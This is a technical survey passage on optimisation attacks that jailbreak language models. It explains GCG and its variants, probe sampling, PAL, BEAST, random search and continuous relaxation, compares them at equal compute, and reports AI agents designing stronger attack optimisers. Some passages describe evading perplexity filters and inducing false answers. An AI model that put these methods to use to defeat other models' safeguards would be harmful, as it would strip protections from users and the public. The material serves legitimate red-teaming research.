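Another approach is to make most of the tests cheaper. In probe sampling, which Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, a small "draft" model filters the candidates, and the large model tests only those that remain. The method measures how well the two models agree and adjusts the filter accordingly. If $B$ is the number of candidates, $\alpha$ the level of agreement and $R$ a fixed setting, the large model tests

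$$(1-\alpha)\frac{B}{R}$$

candidates. With 512 candidates, $R=8$ and an agreement of 0.5, that is 32. If the agreement fell to 0.25, the large model would test 48.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling made each step 3.5 to 4.1 times faster, depending on the task. When Li, Hao and colleagues tested it on their own equipment, the average run fell from 4,549 seconds to 1,463. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues also used probe sampling to speed up AutoPrompt, which works because the filter doesn't depend on how the candidates were proposed.

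Probe sampling is hard to use for finding text that activates an internal feature, because a particular neuron in the large model has no counterpart in the smaller draft model. It can help when the objective is a target text, since the draft model can estimate how likely that text is. The gradient corrections and the changes to the choice of positions don't have this limitation.

Sitawarin and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, also used a second model, in their case because the target was a commercial chatbot whose gradients they couldn't access. An open "proxy" model guided the search, and a ranking rule reduced the number of candidates sent to the target. PAL succeeded on 74% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo with at most 25,000 queries each, about a tenth of the tests in a standard GCG run. The paper also presents GCG++, an improved version of GCG for models with accessible weights, which succeeded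 more than 90% of the time on Llama-2-7B.

### Changing the objective and the source of candidates

The objective can matter as much as the optimiser. When Jia and colleagues added a statement about the reply itself to the target text, success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 54% to 82%, although the average number of steps nearly doubled, to 955. They also started the search from a string that had worked on an easier request instead of from a row of exclamation marks. This change alone cut the average from 510 steps to 180, a larger reduction than their multi-token update achieved. Together, the new target, starting string and multi-token update succeeded on every request in an average of 55 steps, not counting the search for the starting string.

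Neither change addresses the readability of the result. A common measure of fluency is perplexity, the exponential of a text's average cross-entropy under a language model. A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Mu and colleagues measured a median perplexity of about 4,584 for GCG's strings under GPT-2, and still 3,486 after pruning.

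The simplest remedy is to add a fluency term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$ is the average cross-entropy of the optimised string, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both EPO, Thompson and colleagues' method for finding text that activates a feature, and the later ADAPT must trade fluency against the objective. A fluent string that also achieves the objective may be rare or may not exist. According to *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (ICML, 2026), such constraints often prevent the search from producing its target at all. The search is also harder when the gradient comes from the target loss alone, because few of the shortlisted tokens will fit the surrounding words.

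Greedy Coordinate Diffusion replaces the gradient with a diffusion language model, which proposes fluent tokens from the start. Unlike an ordinary language model, it can fill a gap using the text on both sides, which suits a search that changes tokens in the middle of a string. At each step, the program hides tokens at a random subset of positions, uses the diffusion model to propose replacements, and tests a random share of them on the target model. For a 20-token string with 50 proposals at each position, choosing five positions and testing 40% of their proposals reduces the number of tests per step from 1,000 to 100.

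The method needs the target model's loss but not its gradients. According to *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, it had the highest success rate of the methods compared, and perplexity filters detected its strings less often. The restriction to plausible text limits its use in research on model internals. If a feature responds most strongly to an odd sequence that no language model would generate, this search is unlikely to find it.

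### Why the published gains cannot be ranked

Several of these variants have results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which makes it tempting to put them in order. The conditions were too different for that.

| Comparison | Budget | Test of success | GCG | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Guo and colleagues, both corrections | 20 candidates per step | Exact target text | 54% | 87% |
| The same strings | 20 candidates per step | Trained classifier | 38% | 68% |
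| Jia and colleagues, multi-token update | 256 candidates, up to 1,000 steps | Refusal phrases, then ChatGPT, then a person | 54% | 72% |
| Li, Hao and colleagues, MAGIC | 512 candidates, up to 1,000 steps | Refusal phrases, then ChatGPT, then a person | 54% | 74% |
| Mu and colleagues, 30 tokens | 512 candidates, 250 steps | Refusal phrases | 64% | 62% |

The first two rows concern the same strings, but their success rates differ by 16 to 19 points because the tests of success differ. The third and fourth rows look more comparable, though they may not be independent measurements. Both works report exactly 54% and an average of 510 steps for GCG, despite stating different numbers of candidates, and their results for Jia and colleagues' update are also identical.

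Chance also affects these comparisons. With 50 requests, a success rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the difference between 72% and 74% is meaningless. Success rates vary even more for strings optimised for many requests. When Li, Guo and colleagues ran GCG ten times on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 20 candidates per step, the success rate of the resulting strings ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%. On Vicuna-7B, GCG often succeeds on 98% of single requests, which leaves almost no room to show an improvement.

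All these models date from 2023 or 2024, apart from the newer ones in the Faster-GCG tests, so the older scores mainly show how the optimisers developed. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that variants keep reporting improvements over one another but are hard to compare directly. Their own comparison at equal compute is a better basis for ranking them.

The gains from different variants don't always add up either. Li, Hao and colleagues combined MAGIC with several other variants. With momentum, MAGIC's success rate was 70%, compared with 74% on its own. Adding MAGIC to probe sampling left the success rate at 60% and cut the running time by only 5%. Adding it to the full I-GCG method helped much more, keeping the success rate at 100% and cutting the average number of steps from 55 to 23.

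## BEAST, random search and continuous relaxation

A search over text can choose candidate tokens without ranking them by gradient. BEAST draws them from the model's own predictions, and random search picks them at random. Continuous relaxation uses the gradient as image optimisers do, adjusting a blend of tokens in small steps and then converting the blend into real tokens.

### How BEAST builds a string

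*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024) introduced BEAST, short for Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack. BEAST builds its string one token at a time, whereas GCG revises a full-length string. Its two main settings are $k_1$, the number of partial strings BEAST keeps, and $k_2$, the number of continuations it tries for each.

1. Run the model on the fixed prompt and sample $k_1$ different first tokens from its predictions.
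2. For each partial string, sample $k_2$ different next tokens from the model's predictions.
3. Compute the loss of all $k_1\times k_2$ extended strings.
4. Keep the $k_1$ strings with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the strings reach the chosen length.

The program also records the best string of any length, so the result can be shorter than the limit.

Suppose that the prompt is "Describe the sea" and the target is a reply that begins "La mer". With $k_1=2$ and $k_2=3$, the program might hold the partial strings "in a" and "as if" after two tokens. The next round could go as follows, with invented losses:

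| Partial string | Sampled token | Loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| in a | French | 3.2 | Yes |
| in a | poem | 4.9 | No |
| in a | few | 5.0 | No |
| as if | you | 4.6 | Yes |
| as if | I | 4.7 | No |
| as if | to | 5.2 | No |

The next round would extend "in a French" and "as if you". The survivors can begin with the same words. If "in a poem" had scored 4.5, it would have displaced "as if you", and every later string would have begun with "in a".

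The string "in French" would probably work better than any of these, but the search can no longer reach it. BEAST only appends tokens, so the "a" stays, while GCG could replace it at any step. BEAST also scores each beginning before adding the rest of the string, so it may drop one that would have worked well with the right ending. Keeping more partial strings reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

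Appending tokens is a particular problem when the objective is an internal activation measured at the last token. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a feature that responds only to the token "foo". BEAST would produce "foo foo foo" because each new last token must be "foo", even though a different context before a single "foo" might activate the feature more strongly. To address this, they also insert tokens in the middle of the string.

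BEAST needs no backward pass because it gets its candidates from the model's predictions instead of from the gradient, as GCG does. Cardoso and colleagues note that a single forward pass can both score a string and supply the predictions for extending it. This works even when a target text follows the string, because a transformer's output at each position doesn't depend on later positions. With the settings Sadasivan and colleagues used for their strongest results, $k_1=k_2=15$ and 40 tokens, a run scores 225 strings per round and 8,775 in total after the first token. That is about 3% of the 256,000 tests in a standard GCG run.

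The text is more readable than GCG's because every token is sampled from the model's predictions for that position. A larger $k_2$ weakens this effect. For example, if $k_2 = 15$ and the model gives one token a probability of 97%, the other 14 samples must come from the remaining 3%, and step 4 may select one of them for its low loss. Sadasivan and colleagues found that raising both settings together made the search more successful, but also slower, and made its text less readable.

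BEAST can also optimise one string for several prompts. It adds up the model's scores for the next token across the prompts, converts the sums into probabilities, and samples from them. It then ranks the candidates by their total loss, as GCG does.

### One GPU minute

Sadasivan and colleagues gave each method one minute per request on a single 48 GB GPU. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded on 89% of 100 requests, compared with 20% for a gradient-based method designed to write readable text and 46% for PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the prompt. The comparison did not include GCG. Raising the beam settings from 3 to 15 increased BEAST's success rate from 66% to 98% and its running time from ten seconds to 2.65 minutes.

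The criterion was lenient, since a request counted as a success if any of five replies contained no stock refusal phrase, but human raters who read 50 of Vicuna's replies judged 96% to be successes. A filter that rejected any prompt with higher perplexity than all the original requests reduced BEAST's one-minute success rate from 89% to 70%, so most of its successful strings did not make the prompt unusually improbable.

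Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia complied with at least 93% of the requests without any added text, which left little room to measure BEAST's effect. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, BEAST succeeded on only 9% of requests in one minute and 12% in two, which Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The strings that work on Llama-2 may contain tokens the model would rarely predict, but a search with a larger budget would be needed to distinguish this from a lack of time.

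They also used BEAST with two objectives that have no target text. To provoke false answers, they searched for strings that made the model assign as low a probability as possible to its own answer. According to human raters, the share of wrong answers to questions from the TruthfulQA dataset rose from 37% to 52% on Vicuna and from 41% to 53% on Llama-2.

The other experiment was on membership inference, which means working out whether a text was in a model's training data. Sadasivan and colleagues expected BEAST to find a more probable continuation for a text the model had trained on. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, adding this signal raised the average score of one existing test from 58.6 to 59.9 and of another from 56.4 to 59.1. These gains are small, and on Llama-2-7B the second test's score fell from 69.7 to 58.3.

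### Random search

In its simplest form, random search replaces the token at a random position with a random token and keeps the change if the loss falls. This works when improvements are common enough to find by chance. Suppose 1% of substitutions would lower the loss. Testing 512 random substitutions, the usual number in GCG, would almost certainly find at least one improvement, but testing 32 would find one only 28% of the time. If using the gradient tripled the share of good candidates to 3%, the chance with 32 tests would rise to 62%. With 512 tests the chance could barely rise, though the gradient might still help by finding larger improvements.

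Random search uses only slightly less computation per step than GCG, because the backward pass it skips is a tiny part of GCG's computation. Its advantage is that it needs only the value of the loss, so the loss can come from a model whose weights are private or from a measure without a gradient, such as another model's rating of the reply. A yes-or-no test still cannot guide the search until a candidate passes.

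*PAL* defines RAL (Random-search Attack on LLMs) as a version of PAL without the open proxy model that guides the search. RAL instead draws its candidates uniformly at random. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the same change as replacing the gradient with a random tensor, which holds one random number for every token at every position. A shortlist made from these numbers gives every substitution the same chance of becoming a candidate. Like GCG, RAL then moves to the best of its candidates, but it tests only 32 per step.

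Sitawarin and colleagues tested RAL on Llama-2-7B with 50 requests and at most 25,000 queries per request. RAL succeeded on 26% of them, at an estimated cost of $0.60 per success, while PAL without further training of the proxy succeeded on 48%, at $1.54 per success. When they removed the gradient from GCG++, their improved version of GCG, the success rate at writing the exact target text, measured after 1,000 steps, fell from 94% to 78%.

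The fall from 94% to 78% is a better indication of what the gradient contributed than a comparison with the original GCG, which reached 56%. The random version still did better than the original, but GCG++ also used a target text that began with a space, as Llama-2's replies usually do, and this change alone raised GCG from 56% to 76%.

Random search can also change several tokens at once, which can take it out of a local minimum. One version that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested starts by replacing blocks of four neighbouring tokens, then shortens the blocks as the search goes on. If 50 steps pass without progress, it replaces the whole string and starts again.

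### Why a good blend can become a poor string

Continuous relaxation replaces each one-hot vector with a list of weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. Multiplying the weights by the embedding matrix gives a weighted average of token embeddings, sometimes called a soft token:

$$\tilde e=\sum_v w_v e_v$$

One way to keep the weights valid is to compute them from unrestricted scores with the softmax function. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses this method to build a soft token very close to a real one. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a score of 20 for one token and zero for all the others gives that token 99.994% of the weight.

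A gradient can now move the weights in small steps, but the best weights may not resemble any single token. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the loss is the squared distance from the embedding to the point (1, 1). Suppose token P has the embedding (2, 0) and token Q has (0, 2).

| Weight on P | Weight on Q | Blended embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.08 |
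| 0.9 | 0.1 | (1.8, 0.2) | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |

An even blend of P and Q has a loss of zero because their errors cancel. Rounding it to either token leaves that token's error uncancelled, which raises the loss to 2.

The problem is clearer if we add token B from the earlier example, which has the embedding (1, 0.5). Its loss is only 0.25, by far the lowest of any single token. But the only blend of the three tokens with zero loss is still half P and half Q, with no weight on B. Choosing the token with the largest weight would therefore miss B even if the optimiser found the best blend.

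Every real string is also a valid set of weights, so the lowest relaxed loss can't be higher than the loss of the best string. This doesn't limit how much the loss can rise when the weights are rounded to a string. With 20 positions, rounding changes all the embeddings at once, even though each position's weights were optimised to fit the blends at the other positions. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that direct rounding raised the loss sharply, because most of the optimised vectors spread their weight over many tokens.

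### Sampling and projection

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) deals with the rounding problem by sampling near-real tokens throughout the search. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) describes its main idea as a search for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. The program stores a score $\Theta_{ij}$ for every token $j$ at every position $i$. At each step it adds random noise $g_{ij}$ and computes the weights

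$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v\exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so the token with the highest total of score and noise is an exact random draw from the softmax of the scores. A lower temperature $T$ brings the weights closer to a one-hot vector. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, and the noise raises them to 2.1 and 1.3. With $T=1$ the weights are 69% and 31%, while with $T=0.1$ the first token has 99.97%.

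In the toy example, an even distribution over P and Q now has an average loss close to 2 instead of zero, because at a low temperature each sample is close to either P or Q. A distribution concentrated on B has an average loss near 0.25, so the search now favours B. But a low temperature also makes the gradient less useful, because a small change in the scores usually has almost no effect on weights that are already close to 0 or 1.

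After the optimisation, the program samples real strings from the distribution and keeps the best. Ben-Tov and Sharif drew 100 samples. The loss can include terms for fluency and for similarity to an original text (*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024), but their weights need tuning. *SPARTA* (2025), which used GBDA as a baseline for attacks on image segmentation, got its best results with a weight of 1 for fluency and 150 for similarity.

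GBDA can replace tokens but has no simple way to insert or delete them. It also has many more parameters than most tasks require. The usual 20-token string has 640,000 scores, even if only a few tokens need to change.

PEZ computes the loss on real tokens, not blends of them. For each position, it stores a vector that can take any value, finds the token with the nearest embedding, and computes the gradient at that embedding. It then applies the gradient to the stored vector, so small updates can add up until a different token becomes the nearest.

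Suppose the stored vector starts at P, with the three tokens above and a step size of 0.1. The gradient at P is (2, −2), so the vector moves to (1.8, 0.2), then (1.6, 0.4), then (1.4, 0.6). B is now the nearest token, and PEZ has found the best token in three steps. But the gradient at B isn't zero, so the vector keeps moving, and 13 steps later the nearest token is Q, which has a loss of 2. The program should therefore record the best string so far, as with GCG. PEZ also doesn't test alternatives before changing a token, so the new token can be worse than the old one.

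### Gradual restriction to real tokens

Projected gradient descent works directly on the weights. It takes an ordinary gradient step, which can make some weights negative or change their total, and then moves to the nearest valid set of weights. To do this, it subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. If a step produces the weights 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, subtracting 0.15 gives 0.75, 0.25 and zero. This projection removes some tokens from the blend, but more than one may remain.

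Dense-to-sparse optimisation, the method of Hu and colleagues, forces the blends to become simpler as the search succeeds. It limits each position to about $S$ tokens with non-zero weights, where

$$S=\exp(\text{number of target tokens predicted incorrectly})$$

If the model predicts 11 target tokens incorrectly, $S$ is about 60,000, which is larger than a 32,000-token vocabulary, so there is no restriction. With three errors the limit is about 20 tokens, and with no errors it is one. When $S$ is not a whole number, the limit varies between positions. For example, a single error gives $S\approx2.72$, so in a 20-token string the program would allow three tokens at 14 random positions and two at the other six.

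After each gradient step, the program keeps the largest weights at every position, sets the rest to zero, and rescales what remains. This restriction tightens gradually, so the blend has time to reach a low loss before it becomes severe, and the final rounding changes the blend less. After each step, the program also rounds a copy of the string to real tokens, tests it, and stops if it works.

Hu and colleagues object to computing the weights with softmax because it makes the gradient for a token's score proportional to the token's current weight. If the weight falls to 0.0001, the gradient is multiplied by 0.0001, so the weight can hardly recover. Their method updates the weights directly, so a token's weight can grow again even from zero. The objection partly applies to GBDA too, although its noise occasionally gives unlikely tokens a large weight.

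Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Hu and colleagues ran up to 5,000 steps from each of 16 random starting points, using at most 93% of GCG's computation. On 520 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, their method succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 53.8% for GCG, and took an average of 11.1 minutes instead of 20.6. The 16 starts may account for part of the gain, since any one of them could succeed, while GCG revised a single string. Because total computation was similar, the comparison of the complete methods is fair, but it doesn't isolate the effect of gradual restriction.

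The method slowed down once the loss was low, so Hu and colleagues also tried switching to GCG at that point. With eight starts and up to 100 steps of GCG, they reached 96.5% with 67% of GCG's usual computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif later found that GBDA and PEZ performed much worse than GCG at equal compute, but they did not test dense-to-sparse optimisation or projected gradient descent.

The table compares the methods in their basic forms, where "gradients" means white-box access.

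| Method | Access needed | Main cost per step | Length | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Loss and next-token probabilities | $k_1\times k_2$ forward passes | Grows to a set limit | Fairly good, falls as $k_2$ rises |
| Random search, including RAL | Loss only | One forward pass per candidate | Fixed | Poor |
| GBDA | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass per sample | Fixed | Poor without a fluency term |
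| PEZ | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Fixed | Poor |
| Projected gradient descent | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass, plus any test of the rounded string | Fixed | Poor |
| Dense-to-sparse optimisation | Gradients | Two forward passes and one backward pass per start | Fixed | Poor |

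## How much the gradient helps, measured at equal compute

Computing the token gradient takes about as much compute as testing three candidates. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. By a common approximation, a forward pass takes $2N$ FLOPs per token in a model with $N$ parameters, a backward pass takes $4N$, and the gradient needs one of each. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had AI agents redesign text optimisers, and used these figures to give every method the same compute budget. By this count, the gradient accounts for 0.6% of the compute in a standard GCG step with 512 candidates, and about 9% in a step with 32.

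The gradient is therefore worth computing if it improves a step by more than three extra random candidates would. Adding three candidates to 512 makes almost no difference, so even a poor gradient could be worth computing. The size of the benefit still matters, because the gradient requires access to the model's weights and a differentiable loss. A search that did nearly as well without it could be used much more widely.

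### Fourteen optimisers on one budget

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers on four open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each run had 3×10¹⁷ FLOPs, about as much compute as one original GCG run uses on these models, to find a 20-token suffix that made the model begin its reply with a given text. Each optimiser made 180 runs, using 15 harmful requests with three random seeds each on every model. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 on each run by lowest loss, then averaged the ranks.

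| Optimiser | Uses the gradient | Candidates per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Yes | 128 | About 3 |
| MAC | Yes | 256 | About 3.5 |
| GCG | Yes | 512 | About 4.5 |
| RAL | No | 32 | About 5 |
| HotFlip | Yes | None | Last |

PAL normally takes its gradients from a second model, but here it took them from the target model, which makes it a modified GCG. MAC is GCG with momentum, and RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient.

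Some gaps between mean ranks will arise by chance. The Nemenyi test, a standard method for comparing many algorithms on the same tasks, calculates how large a gap must be before it counts as a real difference:

$$\text{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of optimisers, $N$ is now the number of runs, and $q$ is a constant from a statistical table, about 3.35 for 14 methods at the 5% significance level. With 180 runs, the critical difference is 1.48 ranks. PAL's lead over GCG just exceeds this, but MAC's doesn't. GCG and RAL are tied.

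These conclusions are fragile. In the first version of Ben-Tov and Sharif's paper, from June 2026, GCG had a mean rank of about 5, and both PAL and MAC beat it significantly. The formula also assumes that the 180 runs are independent, but each of the 15 requests appears in 12 of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The gradient seems to help, based on a comparison of PAL and RAL, which share the same code and differ only in the gradient and the number of candidates. PAL leads RAL by about two ranks, which is more than the critical difference. RAL still ties with GCG because PAL's other changes to GCG, which RAL also uses, make up for the missing gradient.

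One of these changes is the number of candidates. At equal compute, an optimiser that tests fewer candidates per step can take more steps. The compute needed for 500 steps of GCG is enough for about 1,000 steps of MAC, 2,000 of PAL or 8,000 of RAL. Among the three that use the gradient and test their candidates, the one with the fewest candidates ranked highest, so GCG may have ranked lower only because it tests too many candidates per step. Running GCG with 128 candidates would check this. Ben-Tov and Sharif instead combined PAL's 128 candidates with MAC's momentum. When this hybrid was added to the ranking, it had a mean rank of 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC, but the three were statistically tied.

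On this task, testing choices contributes more than the gradient does. HotFlip, which never tests its choices, did significantly worse than every other optimiser, while RAL, which uses no gradient, did about as well as GCG.

BEAST and a related beam search finished behind most of the other methods, but they stopped after using less than a tenth of the allowed compute, once their strings reached full length. To build a 20-token string, BEAST scores only about 4,300 candidates. When Ben-Tov and Sharif recalculated the ranks at smaller budgets, beam searches did better, because their loss falls quickly and then levels off, but they still ranked behind PAL, RAL and MAC. PAL came first and HotFlip last at every budget, down to a thirtieth of the full one.

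The order also holds under other measures. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a correlation of 0.90 between the ranking by loss and the ranking by the suffixes' success as jailbreaks, where 1 means an identical order. They repeated the comparison with four embedding models, which convert a passage into a single vector so that a search engine can match it with queries. The task was to find 30 tokens that moved a passage's vector towards the average vector of a set of queries. PAL (2.31), MAC (2.48) and GCG (3.14) led again, and were tied because the gaps between them were smaller than the critical difference of 2.03.

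### How well the gradient ranks tokens

Testing the gradient's estimate directly can show where it goes wrong, which a ranking of whole optimisers can't. Cardoso and colleagues did this with a different objective, that of finding text that activates a chosen feature inside the model as strongly as possible. Their features were latents, the units of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to represent a model's activations using a few active units out of many.

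They ran GCG on 50 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with six strings per latent. For each latent, they revisited the most and the least successful search and drew new candidates along the way, half from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients at a position and half from the model's own predictions. They checked how the gradient had ranked the candidates that raised the activation.

A token's rank on the gradient's shortlist of 1,024 had little effect on how likely it was to help. But tokens near the top produced larger improvements, so they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

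Because GCG keeps only the best candidate at each step, a ranking that predicts the size of improvements can be useful even when it barely predicts whether a token will help. Suppose one shortlisted token in ten improves the string, whatever its rank, but the improvements in the top quarter of the shortlist are five times as large as the rest. If GCG draws 32 candidates at random from the whole shortlist, it has a 56% chance of including at least one of the large improvements, compared with 97% if it draws all 32 from the top quarter.

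The gradient is also more useful for roughly separating promising tokens from poor ones across the whole vocabulary than for ranking the promising ones within the shortlist. In Gemma 2, the top 1,024 tokens are only 0.4% of a vocabulary of about 256,000. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, those with better gradient ranks improved the string more often. Within GCG's shortlist, however, Li, Li and colleagues measured near-zero agreement between predicted and true rankings when they designed Faster-GCG.

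The gradient also systematically misranks some helpful tokens. Many of the helpful tokens that came from the model's predictions had excellent gradient ranks, but another group, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had some of the worst. GCG would never test the tokens in this group, however many candidates it drew, because they don't reach the shortlist.

### Different results from the same start

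Because GCG's candidates are random, two runs from the same starting string may end at different local minima. To measure how much this matters, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting strings on 50 latents. The latents came from the last three layers they had sampled, with more chosen from those that had been difficult for GCG. They compared each run's final activation with the latent's highest activation in a large dataset of ordinary text. The median gap between the best and worst runs from the same start was 0.20 of that maximum. For a latent that reaches 50 in the dataset, the best and worst runs would typically finish about 10 apart.

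The starting string also mattered. In 62% of the comparisons, starting from text that the model had generated led to higher activations than starting from random tokens. This is weak evidence about generated text in general. Cardoso and colleagues used only one string of each kind, and they chose these two because they had produced the highest and lowest average results in an earlier test of six strings.

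A single run therefore doesn't reliably show what GCG can find. In their main comparison, on 486 latents, Cardoso and colleagues had GCG optimise six strings in parallel and counted only the best. GCG beat BEAST on 56.4% of the latents, doing better in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. This result is much closer than the one on target texts, but the runs took only about 80 seconds and BEAST kept 128 partial strings instead of 15, so the objective isn't the only difference between the two comparisons.

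### Common and rare improvements

A noisy gradient helps most when good substitutions are rare. Suppose a latent responds to only one token in Gemma 2's vocabulary. A random search that tests 32 tokens at the right position has about a 0.01% chance of including that token. If the gradient ranks the token anywhere in the top 1,024 and the search draws its 32 candidates from that shortlist, the chance rises to about 3%, roughly 250 times higher, even if the order within the shortlist is random. But if one token in ten would help, 32 random candidates already include about three improvements, and the gradient can only help find larger ones.

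A latent's rarity alone doesn't guarantee that the gradient will help. The benefit disappears if the gradient leaves the right token out of the shortlist, which is a real risk with such a latent because the other tokens may give the search little to follow.

*Claudini* tests 33 published optimisers on a task where good substitutions should be rare. Panfilov and colleagues used each optimiser to search for a 15-token string that would, on its own, make a model write ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. A random sequence has no topic or grammar that a string could exploit, whereas an ordinary reply such as "Sure, here is" is already fairly probable, and many strings could make it more so. Each run had 10¹⁷ FLOPs, enough for about 550 standard GCG steps on a model with 7 billion parameters.

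The table lists the average loss per target token over five open models. The last column gives the result after the method's settings were tuned on Qwen-2.5-7B with Optuna, an automatic search program, which tried 100 combinations.

| Method | Published settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| GCG with LSGM and LILA | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Jia and colleagues' multi-token update | 3.88 | 3.20 |
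| Probe sampling | 4.10 | Not tuned |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| Projected gradient descent | 4.44 | Not reported |
| Dense-to-sparse optimisation | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| MAGIC | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| GCG++ | 6.83 | Not reported |
| Faster-GCG | 10.8 | Not reported |
| GBDA | 11.01 | Not reported |
| Random search in blocks | 12.33 | Not reported |
| BEAST | 13.58 | Not reported |

The searches without a gradient failed almost completely. A model that gave every token the same probability would score between 10.4 and 12.5, depending on the size of its vocabulary, and neither random search nor BEAST did better than that on average. Stopping early doesn't explain BEAST's result here, because Panfilov and colleagues restarted it until it had used up its budget. RAL was not among the 33 methods, so these results don't contradict its tie with GCG on easier targets, but they make it unlikely that random search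 would match GCG on every objective.

GCG didn't succeed either. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each target token. The task is hard enough to show differences between the methods, but no published method solved it across all five models.

The ranking of the variants also depends on the task. PAL led Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking, but GCG++, which comes from the same paper as PAL, did worse than plain GCG here. Faster-GCG was far behind, although its paper had reported large savings over GCG on jailbreaks. MAC beat GCG in both comparisons, but not by a decisive margin in either.

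With tuned settings, GCG averaged 3.26, almost the same as the best variant with its published settings. A researcher with a new objective may therefore gain more from adjusting GCG's shortlist and candidate numbers than from switching to another variant. However, tuning on one model can make a method worse overall. It cut dense-to-sparse optimisation's loss on Qwen-2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its average loss over the five models.

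### AI agents as designers of optimisers

The main part of *Claudini* tested whether AI agents could design a better optimiser. Panfilov and colleagues gave an agent the code and results of the 33 published methods, a program that scored new methods on a set of training targets, and a fixed compute budget per run. The agent proposed an optimiser, wrote it, ran it, read the results and repeated this without human help. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, which made 100 attempts at the random-target task. It started on Qwen-2.5-7B, and Panfilov and colleagues moved it to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled.

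The agent overtook the best Optuna result by its sixth version, and by version 82 its loss on the training targets was about a tenth of Optuna's. The more important test used new random targets and two models the agent had never worked with, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

| Model | GCG | Dense-to-sparse optimisation | GCG with LSGM and LILA, tuned | Agent's version 53 | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
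| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 8.62 | 2.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 6.63 | 3.16 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 4.25 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 0.27 | 1.86 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The agent's two best versions averaged 1.85, better than the 2.51 of the best tuned method. The improvement on Llama-3-8B is large and can't come from fitting that model. But neither version beat plain GCG on Llama-2-7B, although the agent had spent 44 of its 100 attempts on that model. The published dense-to-sparse method also beat both versions on Gemma-2-2B.

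The winning design combines two known methods: dense-to-sparse optimisation and LSGM, a gradient correction by Li, Guo and colleagues. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination. Both designs used a milder form of LSGM than the original and fewer parallel starts, six and eight instead of 16.

This design uses about three quarters of its compute on gradients, compared with 0.6% in GCG, because at each step it computes one gradient and tests one rounded string for every start. With its published settings, dense-to-sparse optimisation only matched GCG on average. The advantage came from correcting the gradient and adjusting the settings around it, which suggests that relying heavily on the gradient can help on hard targets if the gradient is good enough.

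Most of the agent's versions changed only numerical settings. Panfilov and colleagues found few new ideas among them, mostly ways to escape local minima. One version counted the steps since each blend had last improved and randomised some of that blend's positions when the count grew too high. It reached a training loss of 0.37, compared with 0.12 for version 82, so the new idea didn't produce the best version on random targets.

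A similar idea did contribute to the best result in another experiment, in which the agent designed optimisers for a single model with 20 billion parameters. The best optimiser starts with GCG steps and tests combinations of the seven best substitutions, much as Jia and colleagues do. After a tenth of the budget, it also replaces random tokens in its best string at regular intervals, first five at a time, then three, then one, and continues the search from the altered string. It reached a loss of 0.23 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.91 for the best published method.

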